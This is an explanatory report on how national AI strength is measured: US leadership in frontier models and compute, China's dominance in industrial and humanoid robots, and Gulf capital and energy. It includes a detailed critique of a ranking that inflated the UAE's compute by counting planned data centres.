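# Where AI strength lies: the United States in frontier models, China in robots and drones, and the Gulf states in capital and energy

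## What is being compared, and how countries' AI strength is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally need human thought, such as writing, programming or steering a vehicle. Producing it takes a chain of industries, from power stations and chip factories to the companies that train and sell the software. No country leads in all of them. American companies build the most capable AI systems and control most of the computing power. China makes most of the world's humanoid robots and small drones. The Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) have money to invest, open land and cheap energy.

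Governments act on judgements about which of these strengths matters most. The US government decides which chips can be exported, the Chinese government decides which can be imported, and Gulf rulers commit billions of dollars to data centres. The figures behind these judgements often measure different things under the same name.

### The layers of the industry

Electricity is the most basic input. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how much AI computing the world has and where it is, and many other analysts start from its data.) China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The Gulf states generate far less than either, but they do so cheaply.

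Chips supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's main supplier is Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Gulf states buy their chips abroad.

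Data centres house thousands of AI chips and supply them with power, cooling and network links. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute brought into service since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. According to Allianz Trade's *GCC Semiconductors Report 2026*, the Gulf had roughly 900 megawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in 2025. Some individual American sites have more capacity than that.

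A model is a program trained by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it gives useful answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can lose that status within months. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the leading frontier models. Chinese companies trail them by some months and publish the best open-weight models. No Gulf company has yet trained a frontier model.

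The layer above the models is software services, meaning chatbots, coding assistants, and paid access to models for other businesses. The United States has a very wide lead in income here. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The Gulf states take part mainly as customers and financiers. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes two decades of Gulf credit and equity flowing into the American AI business.

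The top layer is embodied AI, which is AI that controls a physical machine such as a robot or drone. China's position is strongest in this layer because its factories make far more humanoid robots and small drones than American manufacturers do. The Gulf states buy these machines.

Dividing the AI industry into six layers is a simplification. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design. It finds Chinese and American firms in most or all of the layers, whereas firms from the Gulf, like those from much of Africa and South America, tend to appear in one or two. A country can be self-sufficient in one part of the industry and dependent in another, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats "AI sovereignty" as a series of choices that a state makes layer by layer.

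### The H100-equivalent and the gigawatt

Chips vary so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, as 何 noted, because Chinese buyers rely more on slower models. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak processing speed of one Nvidia H100, which launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

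OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One million could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The unit measures only peak speed, so it does not show whether a site has the networking that the heaviest AI work needs. Some sites lack it, according to *GPU Clusters*, a database of large computing sites by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues.

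Companies and governments tend to give the size of the data centres they announce in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and a site of that size draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The figure is the most power the site can draw. Epoch AI reports that actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity because some equipment is always idle or under maintenance.

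Power figures also differ in which equipment they include. "IT power" covers only the servers, while "facility power" adds cooling and other overheads and is typically about 1.3 times as large. The difference is greater in hot places. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts one Texas site at 1.4 gigawatts of IT power and about 2 gigawatts in total. The typical capital cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

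The amount of compute a gigawatt can power depends on the chips. OpenAI's fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and provided a little over 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia gets about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or less than half a million per gigawatt. A country with abundant electricity can compensate for inefficient chips, but only if it can make or buy enough of them.

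### Location, ownership, use and legal control

Even when total compute is measured correctly, it isn't clear what makes compute "American" or "Emirati". According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the Stargate UAE data centre is under construction in Abu Dhabi, will probably hold chips owned by the Abu Dhabi company G42, will serve OpenAI, and depends on US export approval for its chip supply. Counting the site under one country in a ranking leaves out at least one of these facts.

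Location is the easiest of the four to observe, through customs records and satellite images. It determines which country's electricity the site uses and which country's police can enter the building. But what happens on a country's territory can differ sharply from what its companies do. Liu and Turobov link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, they count one position through its companies and four on its territory.

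Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Analysts call such companies hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres. The 71% covers a different set of chips from the 72% located in the United States. For example, chips in a Microsoft data centre in Europe count only towards the 71%.

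The use of computing power is harder to measure than its location or ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent it from cloud companies. Chinese companies can also rent hardware in data centres outside China, which is known as remote access. Counts of compute inside China exclude that use. Counts of Chinese-owned compute can also omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

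One of the two parts of legal control is authority over a data centre that is already running. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state may claim jurisdiction over activity on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. The researchers collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States, built or planned, and found that American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the share by value was 56%. These estimates are rough because the data end in 2024, investment stands in for compute, and the researchers could identify no operator for 36% of the value. They also stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which still depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

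The other part is power over the supply of new chips. Governments exercise this power mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or sending a technology abroad, often enforced by requiring a licence. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule that had restricted chip sales to the UAE and many other countries. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* recounts that the chips still were not shipped, because older rules required government approval. The U.S. Department of Commerce later authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By 2026 Washington had lifted the licence requirement for named companies in the UAE, the news site Domino Theory reported.

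A buyer's government can also block supply. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips that had been cleared on the American side were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026).

### The ranking that put the UAE second

In August 2025 the Texas company TRG Datacenters published *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which ranks ten countries by total compute. The newspaper The National reported the result under the headline *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025).

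| Country | Place | Clusters | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Power capacity | Share of ten-country total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 187 | 39.7 million | 19.8 GW | 50% |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 8 | 23.1 million | 6.4 GW | 29% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | 9 | 7.2 million | 2.4 GW | 9% |
| China | 7 | 230 | 0.4 million | 0.3 GW | 0.5% |

TRG's ranking credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, a figure that cannot describe working computers. Chip makers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents to the entire world by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's count at the time, and a later estimate is about 20 million. Both are below TRG's figure for the UAE alone, and its total for ten countries is about 79 million. TRG also lists 188,000 chips in the UAE, so each would have to match about 123 H100s, while a TPUv7 matches 2.3.

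The power figure has the same problem. The whole Gulf had 648 megawatts of installed data centre capacity in 2024, or nearly 1 gigawatt including facilities under construction, according to Gulf Data Centre Association figures in PwC's *Data and projections*. Those totals cover all data centres, including those that host websites and company records. TRG's 6.4 gigawatts for the UAE is about ten times the installed total for the region. If the Gulf had finished the full gigawatt and filled it with AI chips as efficient as OpenAI's, it would have had a little over 0.9 million H100-equivalents, about one twenty-fifth of TRG's number for the UAE.

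Planned sites almost certainly explain the gap. TRG took 746 clusters from the database that Pilz and colleagues maintain, which lists both announced and working projects and marks the status of each. TRG does not mention removing the planned sites when it describes its method. It probably left them in, because the database covers only an estimated 10–20% of existing world capacity, and its working clusters could not add up to anything near 79 million. A few very large announced projects were enough to put a country with eight clusters in second place.

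Counting planned capacity also lowered China's ranking. Pilz and colleagues estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's existing capacity and China was second with 15%. TRG, working from the same source, ranks China seventh with half a percent. Little is public about future Chinese projects, so including plans adds a great deal to the totals of countries that publicise theirs and almost nothing to China's. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), America's central bank, handled the same data more carefully. They charted existing and planned capacity separately, left China off the planned chart because information was lacking, and labelled the existing Chinese figure a lower bound.

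MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Megaprojects Push UAE and Saudi to Global Frontlines in AI Development* repeated the error, citing the 6.4 gigawatts as a measure of the UAE's "vast computing resources". Nearly nine months after the ranking appeared, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Plans are still worth tracking because they indicate where money and power may go, but they belong in a separate column with a date.

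### Which country leads by which measure

Other countries would come first in TRG's table if its compilers had sorted it by a different measure. China has the most clusters, and South Korea has the highest share of workers who engage with AI, at 50%.

More careful measures also produce different rankings. The United States leads in compute and, by a much smaller margin, in model quality as measured by test scores. China is well ahead in machines shipped, at least for humanoid robots and small drones. American companies earn the most from AI. For their size, though, the Gulf states have an unusually large amount of state capital available to build data centres, because their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds financed mainly by oil and gas income) serve small populations.

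Three views of the contest follow from these measures. The first is that frontier models and compute decide it. The reasoning, in the words of Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND, is that "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). The second is that industrial use decides it, so the advantage goes to the country that puts good-enough models to work in the most factories and machines, which currently favours China. The third is that capital and energy are becoming the scarce inputs, and that the Gulf states can use them to become a third centre of AI beside the United States and China.

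## The view that frontier models and computing power decide the contest, and why the United States leads in them

The view that frontier models and compute decide the contest has two main versions. Lennart Heim sets out one in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 but argued that this would matter little, because American companies would still own far more chips. He wrote that America's real advantage is "the capacity to deploy and integrate AI in the economy at scale". Chinese models still trail by some months in late 2026, but his argument would hold even if they had caught up.

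In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) give more weight to who builds and hosts the best models. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, they argue that countries that host AI data centres can tax them, regulate them and decide who has access. They also quote the line "No chip, no AI" from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who hold much the same view of the hardware.

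### From capital to chips to models

The argument starts with the cost of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital cost of a current AI data centre. Chips cost roughly the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour save a country little. The advantage goes to companies that can pay for the most chips and get them running soonest.

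More chips allow more experiments as well as larger training runs. Heim points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. He compares a country's chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and can try fewer new designs. In this view, China can train competitive models with a small share of the world's compute, but it cannot support as many frontier companies or serve as many customers.

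The largest training runs have also grown, from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. Heim estimates that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the larger cluster would cost more to power and be harder to engineer. If the growth continues, a chip shortage that Chinese developers can work around now could later keep them from doing the largest runs.

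Better models then attract customers, whose payments buy more chips. Epoch AI offers some evidence for this step, reporting that rapidly growing revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total has grown. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that stronger models give their developers better internal tools for building the next generation, although it is disputed whether AI-driven research can make a lead permanent.

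The same analysis from Epoch AI shows a gap in the argument. The leading laboratories use only a small share of the world's AI compute, so a country's total compute is a poor guide to how good its best model will be. The laboratories can keep increasing their compute quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the total. After that, their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry adds chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding it up further would take "dramatic economic changes".

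Heim's version avoids this difficulty because he values compute for the work AI does once trained. He compares AI systems to "virtual employees" whose number depends on the chips available to run them. He argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can put about ten times as many to work in fields such as drug discovery and logistics. That multiple looks high, because the shares he gives, 77% of world compute for the United States and 12% for China, imply a ratio between six and seven.

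Having computing power is also different from using it. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* finds that 28.3% of the US population has adopted generative AI, which places the country 24th in the world, compared with 54% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. Heim could reply that the number of users reveals little about how intensively companies use AI, and that American data centres also serve customers abroad. Still, his argument depends on American businesses using the chips productively, and owning the chips does not ensure that they will.

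### What the investment figures count

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. The American total rose 160% in a year, while the Chinese total rose 32%. Britain came third with $5.9 billion. Saudi Arabia, the only Gulf state among the top fifteen, received about $2 billion.

These figures come from Quid, a company that tracks investment deals, and cover venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. A few very large deals dominate them. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round was more than three times the Chinese total for the year. Each investment counts toward the country of the company that receives it, so a Gulf fund's stake in an American laboratory adds to the American figure.

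Chinese state money is the best-known omission. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to earn returns and pursue its strategic aims, invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Even if the funds had invested four times that average in 2025, adding them to private investment would leave the United States ahead by more than six to one. The US lead is smaller over a longer period. Private investment since 2013 comes to $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of almost six to one. Adding the guidance funds to the Chinese total would cut the ratio to between two and three to one, though this comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly.

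The US government has spent far less on AI than private investors. It spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That is about a month of American private AI investment at the 2025 rate.

The Quid figures also omit what established companies spend from their own funds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of US economic output. They expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. The Quid figures leave out such spending by Chinese technology companies too, so the ratio of 23 to 1 covers funding for young companies, not the whole industry.

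Adding the $670 billion to private investment would count some money twice. Start-ups spend much of what they raise on renting chips from cloud companies, which use the income to build more data centres. Some of the $670 billion also pays for sites outside the United States.

### The American share of the world's compute

Estimates of the American share of compute fall within a narrow range, even though they measure different things. China's share varies more.

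| What the estimate covers | Date or period | United States | China | Estimate reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Spring 2025 | 77% | 12% | RAND |
| Performance of known computing clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Compute by location | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
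| Newly acquired compute, by location | First half of 2026 | 78% | – | 何 |

The American lead is growing. The 78% for early 2026 covers only new chips, so if it continues, it will raise the American share of the total. Ownership has also become more concentrated, as the five hyperscalers' share was only 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Recent shares count heavily in the total because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

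China's 5% share by ownership understates what its developers can use, because it leaves out smuggled chips and remote access. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would raise the figure to roughly 8%. According to Epoch AI, US export controls generally permit remote access. This access complicates the view that compute decides the contest, since a country's developers can train models on hardware counted in another country's total. However, the owner or its government can cut off that access, and a Chinese company is less exposed to foreign governments when the chips it uses are in China.

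Epoch AI bases its location figures largely on customs records, which show where chips arrived but not whether anyone has switched them on. This matters in the United States, where some companies have trouble finding electricity for the chips they buy.

### Why the United States leads

Chip design is one cause of the American lead. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. The lead no longer depends on Nvidia alone. Broadcom, the American company that ships Google's TPUs, delivered TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's entire stock at the end of 2025 was about the same size, assuming Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of it is right.

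Chip designers depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make almost every leading AI chip. American firms can order from it freely, but US rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made there. Heim reports that TSMC nevertheless made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, and he estimates that they gave China compute equal to about 1 million H100s.

Relying on a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, which China claims, is a risk for the United States too. But a supply disruption would not obviously favour China. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

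The United States has cloud companies large enough to buy and use this supply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent two decades building data centres for ordinary business computing before demand for AI rose sharply, so they already had sites, customers and experience of running data centres. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country. These companies can also pay for construction out of their profits. Younger firms can raise money on the world's largest stock market, on a scale that few other countries could match.

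American laboratories also recruit from abroad, including from China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that China produces more doctoral graduates in science and engineering each year than the United States does, so American universities alone probably could not sustain the country's lead in talent. They argue that computing power also helps attract researchers, because only a handful of countries have the clusters that the most demanding research needs. If they are right, tighter immigration rules would weaken this recruiting advantage even while the stock of chips kept growing.

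Fast construction is a less familiar cause of the American lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the UAE before the war with Iran and 42 in Germany. OpenAI took 13 months to start up the 147-megawatt first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas. Developers can move this fast partly because they can avoid states with slow procedures.

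### Electricity and the cost of delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries to estimate the cost of delay. The model includes construction costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, and the site's value at the end of that period. In the model, an American data centre of this kind is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double and $338 million if the project loses typical state tax incentives.

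American data centres can therefore afford expensive electricity, but they have more trouble coping with delays in getting it. New power sources in the United States took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five. A data centre in Northern Virginia, the main centre of the American industry, may wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

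China has no comparable shortage of electricity. Its reserve margin, the spare generating capacity above peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, according to The Next Web (2026), which calls this twice what is necessary. If electricity were the scarcest input, China would be the natural place to build the largest AI clusters.

The usual reply is that American developers can bypass the grid. Many now generate power on site with gas turbines or engines, which they can usually get in one to two years. Elon Musk's xAI runs roughly 460 megawatts of turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee. On-site generation pollutes, costs more than grid power, and is harder to manage at sites that need several gigawatts. The turbine maker GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard on-site power as a temporary measure until the grid catches up.

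A stronger reply is that China's spare electricity cannot make up for its shortage of chips. According to Carnegie's analysis, China already has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. More generation would not increase its compute until it had more chips. The record so far supports this reply, since the American share of new compute rose to 78% in early 2026 despite the queues for power. This could change if China's chip supply grew quickly while American chips sat idle for lack of electricity.

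### Permits, local opposition and the threat of a tax

Local opposition may be harder to bypass than the grid. Residents object to higher electricity prices, among other things, and some fear that AI will take their jobs. Legislators have proposed bills to block new data centres in Virginia, as well as in Georgia and Oklahoma, which had previously welcomed them. By November 2026, communities' refusal to grant permits had become a bottleneck for the industry, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (ABC News, 2026). Hostility to data centres was a potent issue in that month's midterm elections, in which the Democrats took control of Congress.

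In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second of the ten countries for the value of a new data centre, just behind the UAE. An extra year of delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. The estimates may understate the danger, because they leave out early planning and land permits, when local opponents have most influence. They also assume a site in a friendly state such as Texas.

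However, the ten countries do not include China. An American company that built in Finland or Canada because it could not build in Virginia would still own the chips, and they would be in an allied country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour building abroad in this way. They argue that the United States cannot build all the AI infrastructure it needs at home and should work with a wide group of democracies, which could supply sites, electricity and capital. They would accept the United States hosting a somewhat smaller share of the infrastructure if the foreign sites were in dependable countries.

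President Trump, by contrast, joined AI investors in August 2026 in a campaign to save data centres from the backlash, warning voters against killing "the Golden Goose" (Basu, *Let data reign*, 2026). In October he said that large new sites were "mandated by me to make their own electricity" (Political Wire, *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity*, 2026). He also suggested that developers pay local communities a dividend.

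At a news conference on 20 November, Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then added that they could do so but would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff and gave no details of how the tax would work.

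If the threat became law, it might raise the share of compute on American soil. It would also penalise companies for building abroad when they lack power or permits at home, which is their main way around American delays. Combined with the demand that new sites generate their own electricity, it would leave more projects competing for scarce turbines and seeking sites in reluctant communities. Nobody can estimate the size of the effect without a bill or a penalty rate, and companies may reasonably treat the remark as pressure to build at home.

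### The fall in AI shares

Most of the capital behind the American lead is private, so it depends on the confidence of shareholders and lenders. That confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors doubted the returns on AI spending and worried about how companies would finance it, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They also wondered whether the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction.

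Sales had not fallen with the shares. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Hyperscalers can also use their profits to keep building for some time after share prices drop. Developers that rely on debt have less leeway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that delays add interest and can cause these developers' financing deals to collapse.

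In the Carnegie model, customer demand affects a data centre's lifetime value more than any of the costs do. A 5% rise in revenue increases that value by about 8.5%. If the reverse also holds, a 5% fall would cost the 100-megawatt site about $850 million, more than a year's delay would. A long slump would probably slow American construction more than Chinese, because Chinese state funds can keep spending without a rising stock market. But the chips those funds could buy would still be in short supply.

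## The view that industrial use decides the contest, and China's position in robots

Steam power and electricity raised output in many industries, including in countries that had not invented them. People who hold the second view think AI is also a general-purpose technology of this kind. They expect the country that uses it in the most factories, hospitals and offices to gain the most, even if the best models come from elsewhere.

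Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described this approach to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. He said Chinese policymakers want AI to make existing industries more productive and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

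Kyle Chan also said that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered. He attributes China's approach partly to policy and partly to necessity, since its companies lack chips and capital. The approach is therefore weak evidence that industrial use decides the contest, because a country short of chips would favour a strategy that needs fewer of them whether or not it was better.

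Lennart Heim also judges countries by how widely they use AI, but he thinks their stock of chips limits that use. Kyle Chan gives more weight to suppliers, factories and willing users. He thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match Chinese production because China's supply chain is so deep.

Most of the evidence for Chinese success in software is about popularity. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But download counts don't show how much people use the models, and Kyle Chan accepts that American companies earn far more from theirs. China's lead is larger and easier to measure in machines.

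### Robots already in factories

Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble. Factories worldwide installed about 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, of which 354,000, or 59%, were in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Chinese installations rose 20% that year. The United States came second with almost 38,500 and Japan third with about 36,200.

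About 5 million industrial robots now work in factories around the world. China had 2,027,000 at the end of 2024, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That was about 44% of the world total at the time.

China looks much weaker when its robots are counted relative to its workforce. It has 166 robots per 10,000 employees, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan, according to The Robot Report. The United States, which ranks eighth, is also ahead of China. These figures probably describe 2024. Installations in 2025 would have raised China's figure only to about 195, even if its factories scrapped no old robots that year.

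The total matters for suppliers, who can spread their costs over a huge home market. The ratio better shows how far robots have changed the way a country works, and on that measure China still has a long way to go. The federation forecasts that Chinese demand for robots will rise 5 to 10% annually through 2029 as the population ages and factory workers become scarcer.

Robot installations in China are also spread unevenly across industries. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that electronics companies installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700, together 72% of the total. Installations fell 37% in food and beverages and 92% in textiles.

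Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 industrial robots at home in 2025, five times as many as the United States installed. Their share of the home market fell from 57% to 55% because their sales grew by 15% while foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) cites the 55% share as a sign of Chinese makers' expanding presence but omits the earlier 57%.

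Many of these machines repeat a single movement and need little AI. Their numbers show that Chinese industry can install and maintain automation on a vast scale, which should help it adopt smarter machines later, but not that it is already ahead in using AI. Humanoid robots are a more direct test of the view, because a machine with arms and hands meant for many jobs depends on AI to see, plan and move.

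### Two counts of humanoid robots

The two most detailed public counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 come from two market research firms, Smart Analytics Global, which is based in California, and Counterpoint Research (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's results.

| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint |
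|---|---|---|
| World shipments | About 19,100 | Over 22,000 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 272% | Nearly 300% |
| AgiBot (Shanghai) | About 8,400 | About 9,700 |
| Unitree (Hangzhou) | About 5,900 | Over 7,000 |
| Galbot | – | Over 1,100 |
| UBTECH | – | About 1,000 |
| Leju | – | 650 |
| Share of Chinese makers | Over 97% | At least 86% (top five firms) |
| Forecast for all of 2026 | Almost 60,000 | Over 50,000 |

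The 97% and 86% figures are consistent because Counterpoint's 86% covers only the five largest makers, all of them Chinese. The other 14% includes smaller Chinese companies as well as foreign ones.

The totals differ by about 2,900 robots, and estimates for AgiBot and Unitree alone explain roughly 2,400 of that. The two firms that compiled the totals likely define "humanoid" or "shipment" differently, since overlooked small manufacturers cannot explain most of the gap. AgiBot sells two-legged robots, smaller models and wheeled machines with arms, and Smart Analytics Global counts all three, according to humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* (2026). The market research firm IDC says robotics data have no standard benchmark.

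Counts for 2025 vary even more. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the research firm Omdia's estimate of about 13,000 humanoids worldwide, and two weeks later reported IDC's figure of about 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts robots installed rather than shipped. A Chinese industry alliance put shipments by Chinese companies alone at about 20,000, according to the trade site CNMRA. A growth rate that takes its 2025 figure from one firm and its 2026 figure from another is therefore unreliable.

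American makers are far behind in every count. Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, by Omdia's figures. Neither research firm's summary for early 2026 lists them separately, but the Smart Analytics Global total leaves fewer than 600 robots for all makers outside China combined. Tesla uses its humanoids in its own factories and has shipped none to outside customers, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most Profitable Humanoid Robot Company* (2026).

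### Why China makes so many

The first cause is the supply chain for other goods. Electric cars, smartphones and humanoid robots share many parts, including batteries, motors and sensors, and Kyle Chan argues that China's strength in cars and phones carries over to humanoids. The most important parts are actuators, the motor units that move each joint. In *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger expects the world market for them to reach $35 billion to $105 billion by 2035. Car makers are also early testers of humanoids, and Xiaomi and NIO have both tried them on their assembly lines.

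Some robot makers have gone further and make the parts themselves. Unitree makes its own motors, gearing, controllers and laser sensors, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). The company told investors that it designs and makes over 90% of its core components itself, China Daily reported.

Nearby suppliers and test sites shorten the time between designs. Unitree launched its first humanoid in August 2023 and had released four series by March 2026. Galbot launched a robot for heavy loads in January 2026 and announced in March that the robot had passed tests on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. Competition also speeds up development. China had more than 140 humanoid makers and more than 330 models in 2025, according to government figures in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*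 (Chan Ho-Him, Associated Press, 2026).

Prices have fallen quickly as a result. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about $85,000 in 2023 and about $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, while the company's gross margin rose to about 60%. The average price fell partly because Unitree's popular G1 is smaller and simpler than its first model. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that local parts help make Chinese humanoids at least 20% cheaper on average than foreign ones.

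Low prices are most common among the robots that do the least factory work. UBTECH sells its Walker S2 mainly to car and electronics manufacturers. The robot costs over $240,000, nearly 18 times as much as Unitree's G1, according to Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?*. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, judges Chinese humanoids "far too expensive for widespread deployment", even though they are cheaper than foreign ones.

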